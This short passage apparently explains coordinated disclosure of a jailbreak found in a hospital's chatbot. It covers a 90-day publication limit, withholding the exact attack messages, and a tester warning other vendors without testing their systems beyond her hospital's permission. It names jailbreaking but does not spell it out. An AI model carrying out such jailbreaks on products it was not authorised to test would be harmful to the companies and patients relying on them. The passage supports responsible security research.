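The latest publication date is 90 days after the report, a common limit in proposals for good-faith research. The hospital could publish sooner if everyone had finished the repair. If the supplier missed the deadline, the hospital should still publish the report so that patients and other customers could decide whether to keep using their chatbots, but it should leave out the exact messages.

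The tester can warn the makers of other products without first proving that their products have the flaw. Her permission from the hospital doesn't cover trying the jailbreak on a bank's chatbot. She can report that the attack works on one product, explain why it might work on others, and leave each company to test its own.
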